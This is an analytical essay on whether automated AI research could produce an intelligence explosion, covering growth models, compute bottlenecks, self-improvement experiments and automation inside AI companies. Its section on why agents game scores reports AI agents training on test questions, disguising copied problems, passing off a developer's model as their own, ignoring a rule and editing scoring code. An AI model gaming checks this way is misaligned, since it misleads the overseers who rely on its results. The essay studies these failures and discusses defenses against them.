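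Part of the reason is that loops can strengthen each other. For example, 1% better software might speed up software research by 0.8% and chip research by 0.3%, while 1% better chips might speed up chip research by 0.8% and software research by 0.3%. Neither loop would sustain itself alone, since 0.8 is below 1. But when software and chips both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, so together they accelerate. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to singular growth within six years. That figure is best read as "very fast", for the reasons Ord gives. The simulation also starts from fully automated software research, so it provides little evidence about how soon people's share of that research will disappear.

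Tadepalli's model covers that earlier stage. In it, AI never takes over every task, but the human share keeps shrinking, and progress can still accelerate without limit if AI fast enough becomes able to do more of the tasks and needs less compute for each one. Without the first change, the tasks left to people slow down the rest. Without the second, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labor over more and more work.

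With σ at 0.61, each doubling of the total research done so far has to shrink the human share by a factor of at least 1.3. Tadepalli estimates that it has been shrinking by a factor of about 2.5. Even at σ = 0, the strict case in Amdahl's law, the requirement is only a factor of 2. The margin is much smaller for the second condition, which requires each doubling of total research to make AI twice as efficient. The estimate is a factor of 2.1. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too weak.

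The estimate for the human share relies on METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines this with the lengths of METR's test tasks and concludes that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work people still do, so a human share of 10% would fall to 4% and then to 1.6%. Slightly less than half of this progress came from better software, which is the only source of progress when the stock of chips is fixed. The method assumes that a task is hard for AI only if it takes people a long time. But choosing a research direction might take an experienced researcher an hour and still be beyond an AI that can program for a week. If the last few percent of the work consists of such choices, the human share could stop shrinking while the time horizon kept rising. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to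 automate.

These results are compatible with the finding that the loop is currently too weak. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its strength at one moment, while Tadepalli asks where it will end up if past trends continue. A loop could be well below the threshold while people do half the work and pass it when they do only a hundredth.

Both of the more optimistic models assume that a company automates whatever AI can do. If people permanently reserved some tasks for themselves, the human share would stop shrinking once only those tasks were left. If they kept 1% of the tasks, a fixed staff's research output in Tadepalli's model could never exceed 100 times its original level at σ = 0, or 10,000 times at σ = 0.5. Progress would eventually slow down because ideas keep getting harder to find. But it could speed up enormously first, so keeping people in the loop would not by itself prevent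 rapid progress.

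## What past research data say about diminishing returns and compute

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms. In every case they studied, effort was rising and each researcher was achieving less. Doubling the density of a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, a figure Thorstad cites from this work. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the fall in productivity at about 6.8% a year, which halves it roughly every ten years.

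This shows that β is above zero, but not that *r* is below 1. Chip density doubled about every two years, or about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. The 18-fold increase in researchers amounts to just over four doublings. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, so *r* was about 5. If better chips had enlarged the research workforce in the same proportion, progress would have accelerated rapidly. The value of *r* for labor alone must be lower because Bloom and colleagues measured effort in money, which also pays for equipment, as Chan and colleagues point out.

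According to Cunningham and colleagues, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also found in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that software progress would slow if the number of human researchers stayed the same. In a full loop, the number of AI researchers would keep growing, so forecasters need an estimate of *r* for AI itself.

### Estimating *r* for AI

If efficiency doubles twice while research effort doubles once, *r* is 2. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by counting each field's papers in OpenAlex, a catalog of research. For efficiency, they used existing estimates of how fast each field's software was improving.

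Their central values for *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so *r* could easily be below 1 in either field.

The data are also poor. Each field has one average growth rate instead of a yearly record, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume steady progress. A count of language papers leaves out ideas from elsewhere, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. The fit gives a λ above 1, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone.

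They also tried measuring effort at a single company, OpenAI. From 2022 to 2025, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Compute takes up roughly two-thirds of the research budget, so the weighted growth in effort is about 3.2-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year, which makes *r* about 0.96. This estimate leaves out the academic research that OpenAI learned from, which has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would raise *r*.

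In all these estimates, "effort" includes chips. But in a software-only loop, the stock of chips is fixed and only the AI labor grows. If compute makes up two-thirds of the effort and labor can partly replace it, doubling the labor raises total effort by only 26%. On this assumption, Ho and Whitfill calculate that every value of *r* falls by two-thirds, so even 1.9 becomes about 0.6.

### The tenfold projection

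The projection by Chan and colleagues, in which progress becomes ten times faster about 17 months after full automation, uses the uncorrected values. Besides letting training efficiency stand for labor and taking Jones's equation far beyond its tested range, it assumes that:

- AI can do all the research from the first day.
- λ and β keep their historical averages while algorithms improve more than 300-fold.
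- Neither compute nor data holds back the research.

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the assumption about compute. In the projection, each doubling takes 24% less time than the last. With Ho and Whitfill's correction and the same λ and β, each doubling takes about 46% longer than the last. The first three then take 4.5, 6.6 and 9.6 months, so progress slows even though AI does everything.

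Chan and colleagues say the projection holds only if no other bottleneck appears. They also note that *r* could be higher than estimated, because most estimates leave out gains from post-training and from better tools for agents. Nobody has quantified the effect of these gains, so the projection is best read as what happens if compute turns out not to matter much.

### Do experiments have to keep growing?

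Ho and Whitfill's correction is too harsh if labor can easily replace compute, and too mild if it can't replace compute at all. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which is true. They collected figures on staff, pay, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The data cover 2014 to 2024 but include only 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

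Over that period, computing became much cheaper compared with researchers' pay. If compute can easily replace people, companies should have responded by buying far more of it per employee. How strongly they responded gives σ, which here describes how easily labor and compute replace each other.

In the first model, which measures compute as raw computing power, σ is 2.58. This means that when pay doubles relative to the price of computing, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee. At that value, labor and compute are good substitutes, so a loop with *r* above 1 could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips.

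The second model counts experiments instead, and assumes that useful experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. These runs have grown so quickly that the price of an experiment has risen faster than researchers' pay, even though each calculation is cheaper. Companies have still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that extra researchers can't make up for fewer experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the model doesn't allow negative values.

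At σ = 0, a million extra AI researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more experiments. Better algorithms don't help either, because the company would also use them in its frontier runs, and the experiments would have to grow to match. With a fixed number of chips, progress could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find, and in that case a fixed human staff could produce an explosion without any AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

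The same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments must grow with frontier training runs, and they can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, so the data cannot show companies running more or fewer of them as prices changed.

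A statistical argument for the second model is that adding training compute to the first as a control changes σ completely, which shouldn't happen if the first model is correct. I think this is weak evidence, because research compute in these data is training compute divided by three, so the control is already part of the quantity that the model has to explain. The first model is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but when they calculate prices differently, the first model's σ falls from above 1 to 0.89.

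Epoch AI has estimated a very different split between experiments and training. By its estimate, OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about 10% went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. Epoch AI based this on reports of OpenAI's total compute bill and its own estimates of each model's training cost. It counted trial runs as experiments, which may explain part of the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues list later estimates with similar proportions for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 models.

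Using the wrong ratio matters only if the true ratio changes, because otherwise the error would shift every observation by the same amount. The true ratio probably does change. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while the final training run of its flagship model got smaller.

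The 90% figure doesn't prove that experiments are a bottleneck. A company might run so many experiments because it has no substitute for them, or because chips cost less than the researchers' time they save. But the figure does show that models could miss a lot by leaving experiments out. Tadepalli, for example, leaves this bottleneck to future research.

A direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare what they discover, as Ho and Whitfill propose. This would be expensive with people, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Companies could also check their own records to see how often the methods that did best in small experiments also worked best at full scale.

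### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency mostly fall between threefold and tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues take the threefold figure, which is for pretraining alone, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). For the whole training process, they cite one estimate of 3.5-fold and another of tenfold, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Companies have published little about the training compute of models since 2024, so outsiders can't tell which estimate is more accurate.

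The choice of rate makes a large difference to forecasts. In the tenfold projection, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which corresponds to a gain of about 6.3-fold a year. If the true rate is threefold a year and nothing else changes, progress takes about 29 months to become ten times faster, compared with 17 in the projection. If the true rate is tenfold a year, the same speedup takes about 14 months.

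A more basic problem is that the gains from better algorithms may depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the inventions behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They replaced newer components of a small modern network with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most of the replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

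The biggest change was from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. This change and the smaller improvements together made a small network only 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues also added published estimates for changes they didn't test, but could still explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

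Most of the missing gain appears only in larger networks. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending both curves to the compute of 2023 models gives the Transformer a 352-fold advantage. At that scale, a better balance between model size and training data adds another factor of 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch to the Transformer and the better balance account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

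The figure of 352 is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest network had 29 million parameters. A slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the figure a lot. The study also stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning became so important. But its central finding doesn't depend on the exact figure, because the Transformer's lead was already growing within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

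If progress mostly comes from changes like these, a company with a fixed stock of chips can't expect its algorithms to keep improving at the historical rate. Past estimates of *r* would also be too high, because they count gains that needed more compute as software progress. This is hard to check against recent experience because frontier companies keep adding chips. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

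The measured rate of efficiency growth can depend on the baseline researchers choose. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use the same extra improvement, so their developer invents nothing new after the first model. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers because they are always twice as efficient.

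This also affects how much compute it takes to find good ideas. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. That would favor Whitfill and Wu's second model. But Gundlach and colleagues worked out the Transformer's large-scale advantage from tiny networks, so if their method is sound, small experiments can sometimes predict what will work at the frontier. However, they knew the answer in advance, unlike a company testing a new design.

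Testing each new algorithm at several sizes would show how often such predictions are correct. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish efficiency estimates at different scales, along with the training compute of recent models.

Better data may account for some of the progress that these estimates credit to algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test this, but they cite a comparison in which the efficiency of most older web datasets differed by less than a factor of three, while one newer dataset reportedly gave a tenfold gain. Ho and Whitfill suggest controlled experiments to separate the effects of data and algorithms. If most of the gains came from data, they would consider a software explosion less likely, though AI might also learn to make better data.

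### The length of a training run

Even with plenty of chips, a large training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much this limits progress.

Their tenfold projection would reach the limit early. The first three doublings of efficiency take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months, so the third is already shorter than one long training run. Once progress is ten times faster, a doubling takes about two weeks. If a company started a three-month run at that point, its algorithms would be more than 100 times as efficient by the end, and the new model would be badly out of date.

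The company would have to shorten its training runs, which better algorithms would make easier, or rely on post-training. Otherwise the projection fails, because more efficient training doesn't give the company better AI researchers until it has trained them. Companies could help settle this by reporting how long their runs take and how much of each model's improvement comes after pretraining.

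## Experiments in which AI systems improve AI systems

Historical data describe research done by people, so researchers have tested how well AI does the same work by giving AI systems small parts of AI development and measuring the results. People chose the goal and the score in every experiment, so these are partial loops at most. The experiments differ in what the AI could change and in whether a success made it better at its next attempt.

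### Searching for better programs

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. The system uses Gemini models to rewrite a program repeatedly and an automatic test to decide which versions to build on. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system sped up part of Gemini's own training.

A chip can't multiply the very large matrices used in training in one go, so a small program called a kernel cuts them into tiles and multiplies those. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip, and engineers had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule like this:

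1. Engineers supply a working program, mark the lines that may change, and write a function that scores any version of it. Here the score was the kernel's running time on real chips.
2. A controller, which is ordinary software, picks one earlier version from a database as the parent and a few others as inspiration.
3. The controller puts these versions and their scores into a prompt and asks Gemini for an improvement.
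4. Gemini returns an edit, made up of lines to find and lines to put in their place.
5. The controller applies the edit and runs the new version to get its score.
6. The new version goes into the database with its score, and the process returns to step 2.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineers' rule takes 100 microseconds on average. Gemini's first edit raises that to 104, and its second lowers it to 96. The second is a better starting point for further edits, one of which might lower the time to 91. Nobody has to judge the edits, and a bad one wastes only the time it takes to run.

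The team also made cheating difficult. AlphaEvolve could change how the kernel divided the matrices but not the multiplication itself, so a bad rule could slow the kernel but not make its results incorrect. The team collected matrix shapes from Google's engineers, used half of them in the search, and tested the winning rule on the other half.

The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of training time, so by Amdahl's law, even reducing its runtime to zero would have saved only that much. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, a 1% saving equals about three days of progress at that rate.

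The gain fed into another round, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini. A better model also makes AlphaEvolve search better. When the team replaced its mix of Gemini models with a single small one, the results got worse. AlphaEvolve and Gemini therefore form a self-improvement loop, but Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that improvements take months to reach AlphaEvolve's next version.

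The engineers' time saved may matter more than the 1%. AlphaEvolve took days to do work that had taken people months, according to the white paper, or weeks, according to the public announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It also found a scheduling rule for Google's data centers that recovers otherwise idle computing capacity, equal to 0.7% of the total. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that engineers regularly used the system to design the company's next AI chips and had built a circuit it designed into them. These gains reach later models through hardware, which is the slower route.

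People still do a lot of work before such a search can start. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the score until the system produced valid solutions. People may also have to step in later. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a contest to write fast kernels in which agents did the searching, but when progress stalled, the human team switched to a different family of models or told the agents to debate each other. Once it was running, Meta's system, *KernelEvolve* (2025), made some production workloads 1.5 to 2 times faster and cut development from weeks to hours.

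Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a much simpler loop in 2026 called autoresearch. An agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains it for a few minutes, and keeps the change only if the model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the results for nanochat, Karpathy's small open-source chatbot. The agent ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that carried over to the real training run. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

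Only about one trial in 35 produced a lasting gain, a success rate few researchers would have the patience for. Each success made nanochat faster and gave the next trial better code to start from, but it did not improve the agent, which ran on an existing frontier model. The company Prime Intellect later ran 10,000 such trials and beat the human baseline, which shows that more trials can produce larger gains, at least on a small model that trains in minutes.

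### An agent that edits itself

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system doing the research itself changes. The name refers to the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

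The system starts with a coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, it picks an agent from its archive, favoring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent reads the records of its attempts at a coding test, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its own code. The resulting agent takes the test and joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a later version might turn its idea into something useful. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

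After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on a subset of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. A separate run on a second test, Polyglot, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were the kind a human engineer might make. For example, the agent began to view a few lines of a file instead of all of it, and to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

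Improving the agent is itself a coding task, so the gain fed into the next round by design. To test whether this mattered, Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version improved quickly at first and then leveled off, so letting the improver change seemed to help.

The improvements were also fairly general. Zhang and colleagues ran the search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5% in the finished agent, compared with 19% in the original. Results were mixed when they changed the test. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench doubled the original agent's score on Polyglot, but the one that evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%.

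The system could not retrain its model, rewrite its tests or change how it picked parents. The fixed model was the most important limit. Anthropic reports that newer models have since come close to a perfect score on SWE-bench, a far bigger gain than two weeks of self-editing produced. Rewriting the software around a model is fast, but the model's abilities soon limit the gains, as Ord expected of quick loops.

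Some later systems remove one of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, whose procedure for making changes can also be changed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which appears in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by the success of all of an agent's descendants, so it can favor a mediocre agent that tends to produce good successors. Self-editing has also become cheap. *Recursive Self-Improvement* mentions an agent that spent 17 hours and about $50 working on the software around the model Kimi K3, and raised its score on a test of command-line tasks from 69 to 79 out of 89.

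### Agents that do research

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

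The improvement between the two models is striking, but the comparison with people is less exact. Anthropic reports how long a person needs to reach a fourfold speed-up, not the largest speed-up a person could reach with more time. A 52-fold gain is also possible only if the starting code is slow. Engineers had already tuned Gemini's kernel carefully, and a 23% gain there was a success. The test shows how good Claude has become at this kind of work, but the 52-fold speed-up is a poor guide to how much faster Claude could make Anthropic's real training code.

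In another study, Claude agents both chose and ran the experiments. Anthropic asked them how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. This matters because people may have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. A method scores 0% if the strong model does only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. In a hypothetical case, the supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 70% closes half of that gap, so it scores 50%.

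Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which worked in parallel and shared their findings, recovered 97%. They used about 800 hours of combined working time and $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents came up with every hypothesis and designed every experiment.

The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The 97% figure therefore measures how well they did in one test setting, and Anthropic can't use the method as it stands to train the next Claude. This doesn't show that the agents did bad research, since small experiments by people often fail at scale too. The agents also put in perhaps ten times as many hours as the two people, though many companies would pay $18,000 for such a result if it held up.

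The AI Scientist, which Foerster and Clune helped to create, covers even more of the research process. It proposes an idea, writes and runs the code, and produces a paper, which a second AI system reviews. A paper on the system appeared in *Nature* in 2026. In the best-known test, the team submitted three papers written by the system to a workshop at a machine learning conference, with the organizers' permission. One scored well enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

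People chose which three papers to submit, and the workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, so acceptance was a modest standard. The papers didn't improve the system that wrote them. Peer review is also a poor target for a self-improvement loop. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) observe in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, that automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims are hard to check.

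*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the work of an AI company. It gave agents ten hours and one powerful chip to improve a small pretrained model's score on a test. The agents had to find their own data on the internet and write all the training code. The experiment used four such models and seven tests, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and health advice.

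In the March 2026 results, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own post-trained versions scored 51.1%. Progress had been quick. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reached only 9.9%.

The untrained models often gave correct answers in the wrong format, and just showing them a few worked examples raised their average to 18.1%. Most of the remaining difference comes from one test, in which a model has to write correct commands for other software. Opus 4.6 raised the score on that test from under 2% to 76%. On four of the other six tests, the models it trained did no better than untrained ones that had been shown examples.

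On a few narrow tasks, agents trained models that outscored the developers' own versions. One agent trained Google's Gemma model to 89% on the software-command test, while Google's version scored 67%. However, the agent only had to raise that one score, whereas Google's engineers were building a model that could do many things. Nearly all the agents relied on the simplest method, training the model to imitate good examples, and many stopped well before their ten hours ran out.

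Scores have risen since. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (November 2026) lists several systems that do better by giving the agent more structure. One records which datasets it has tried, and another divides the job into explicit stages. *RSI-Dojo* itself generates many post-training tasks so that a model can learn from records of agents attempting them. Every PostTrainBench run starts afresh, whereas this approach would train the model that does the next round of work on experience from earlier attempts.

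### Why clear scores work and why agents game them

In all these searches, most ideas fail, but that doesn't matter much if a computer can spot the few good ones with almost no time or computation. AlphaEvolve and autoresearch could therefore make progress with models that were usually wrong. A clear score also means that no one has to read every result, so loops spread first to work that had such a score. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counted 45 self-improving systems and found that 31 used targets that a machine could check exactly, such as a set of software tests. The other 14 used looser signals, such as success in a simulated environment.

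The survey by Chen, Wang and Qu ranks such signals by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's evaluation of its own work at the bottom. Systems with more reliable signals have shown stronger self-improvement. With signals near the bottom of the ranking, a system can appear to improve when it hasn't. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a system whose built-in judge approved more and more of its answers while the number of correct answers stayed the same.

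An agent that tries enough changes will probably find some that score well by chance, even if it doesn't game the score. Suppose it tries 700 changes that make no difference, and each score varies a little at random. The best of the 700 will typically score about three standard deviations better than the original, which would be convincing evidence if it were the only change tried. Testing the winners again on something the search has never used helps rule out luck. Karpathy's 20 changes are credible because they carried over to the real training run.

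Gaming is harder to deal with because the score really goes up. A search keeps any change that raises the score, whether or not it is what people wanted. A more capable agent, or one that searches for longer, is more likely to find a shortcut that the designers missed.

PostTrainBench prohibited agents from training on the test questions. An AI judge checked their work, and any run that broke the rules got the untrained model's score. Rank and colleagues still found 23 violations by five different agents. One agent repeated all 448 questions of a science test ten times in its training data and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit to the test. Others wrote test questions into their scripts and labeled them as synthetic examples. In one case, Opus 4.6 copied programming problems and changed only the function names, which made the copying harder to spot.

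Agents cheated in other ways too. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model as its own. Early in one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that the rules banned it from using OpenAI's models to generate training data, but it did so hours later. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see. In an earlier version of the benchmark, an agent changed the scoring code itself.

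Opus 4.6 had both the best score and the most violations, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents game scores more. That may be true, but their data support it only weakly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-best score, 21.6%, and no violations. Opus 4.6 also had three times as many runs as some of the other agents, and so more chances to break a rule. The judge can also make mistakes, and it will miss more of the cheating that is subtle.

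Practical defenses include restricting what the AI may change, as engineers did with Gemini's kernel, and keeping a hidden test for the end. *Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that agents should be free to edit their tools and instructions but never the test that judges them. This is sensible, but people must still write the test and replace it once agents have learned to exploit it. An agent that wrote better tests could take over that job, but someone would have to check that the new tests were harder to pass and not just easier to exploit.

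### How rarely the loop closes

The experiments differ most in what the AI could change and what carried over from one round to the next.

| Experiment | What the AI could change | What carried over |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Marked lines of a program | Better programs, and slightly faster training of later Gemini models |
| Autoresearch | The training code of a small model | Better training code, but the same agent |
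| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and instructions | A better agent, but the same model |
| Anthropic's speed test | Code that trains a small model | Nothing beyond the test |
| Weak-to-strong study | Hypotheses, experiments and methods | Findings that the agents shared during the study |
| The AI Scientist | Ideas, experiments and papers | Nothing that improved the system |
| PostTrainBench | Training data and methods for a small model | Nothing, since each run starts afresh |

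These famous cases are typical of the field. Chen, Wang and Qu sort the 1,250 papers in their survey, all from 2024 to 2026, by who or what confirms that a change is an improvement. In some systems, a person reviews every change. In others, an automatic signal accepts or rejects changes while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system makes, checks and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all the papers belong to the second group, and closed loops are rare in every research area the survey covers. Loops that also change their own criteria for improvement are the most consequential kind and among the rarest.

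A loop that is closed in this sense can still be far from a full loop. A chatbot that updates its own notes without asking anyone would count as closed, but it isn't building its successor. The survey covers only published research, so it would miss a closed loop inside an AI company that hasn't published the work. It also sorted the papers mostly by keywords in their titles and abstracts, which is reliable enough to show a broad pattern but not to classify borderline cases.

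Few studies have properly tested the claim that matters most for an intelligence explosion, that the improver itself gets better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng read 114 studies in full, and 26 of them made this claim. Only four studies tested it fairly, by giving an early and a late version of the improver the same starting system and the same budget, and then comparing what each produced.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison of a changing improver with a fixed one is useful, but it doesn't isolate how good each is at improving code. By the end of the two runs, the improvers were working on different agents, so part of the difference in results could come from those agents. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues would have to give the original agent and the final one the same code to improve.

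Reruns are also rare. Of the 90 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement, only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and checked the results independently. One successful run may depend heavily on a lucky early discovery. These gaps leave little evidence on whether the gains from one round make the next round easier, which is an input the growth equations require. The gaps don't show that the loops fail to improve themselves.

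### People working with AI

Most AI research still involves people, so the effect of AI on their work matters as much as what agents do alone. In the best-known experiment on this, in early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterward they still thought it had made them about 20% faster.

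The participants knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to contribute, and they used tools from early 2025. They also spent extra time checking and correcting the AI's code. The result was surprising but sound for those people and tools, though it is now dated.

In early 2026, METR reported from a follow-up study that programmers from the first study now took about 18% less time with AI, although the uncertainty range included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers left out tasks they were no longer willing to do without AI. AI presumably helped a lot with those tasks. By October 2026, METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled and credited AI with most of the increase.

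The programmers had just done the work with and without AI, yet they were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. Their mistake is still relevant because many figures for how much AI helps inside AI companies, including the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, come from asking people the same kind of question.

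## What early automation looks like inside AI companies

Records of what people and agents did are more reliable than opinions about how much AI helped. Records that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 show a partial loop in which agents do a large and fast-growing part of the work. But most of these records measure activity, such as lines of code, experiments or hours of agent time. A laboratory can become several times busier without its models improving any faster, so showing that progress has sped up requires separate evidence.

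### What agents took over first

Writing code was the first work that agents took over at Anthropic. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to the company's codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*. Engineers mostly supplied the goal and reviewed the result.

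OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts the text that the company's researchers' agents produced into Epoch AI's six phases of research, from *decide* to *communicate*. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August, agents were producing more in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a tiny share.

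A plan takes far fewer words than a program, so that tiny share doesn't prove that agents have little influence over plans. OpenAI says more clearly that people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In Epoch AI's terms, agents do much of the *build* and *run* work, while people still do the *decide* work and the part of *analyze* that determines what happens next.

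Researchers at OpenAI also get help differently when an experiment won't run. They used to ask other teams, but daily posts to one of the main channels for such requests have fallen, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the requests have moved. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance drop, and one team stopped holding them.

A routine upgrade at Anthropic once began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, and then confirmed a fix. In about two hours, it did what Anthropic considers two or three days of normal work.

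### How often the agents succeed

Anthropic counts a Claude Code session as a success if a Claude model judges that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like, the success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76% in May 2026. Because the mix of tasks changes over time, these figures could understate the real improvement if engineers send Claude harder problems as they come to trust it, or overstate it if they have learned which problems to keep for themselves.

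OpenAI sorts tasks by how long a person would need to do them. In September it reported that success rates had generally risen since January, but that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to intervene at least once. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March.

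Success rates varied widely around the average. Udinmwen (2026) reports for the technology site TechRadar that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models. Programming therefore includes some of the work that agents do worst, although they took it over first. Serving code is probably difficult because it has to be both correct and very fast on expensive chips.

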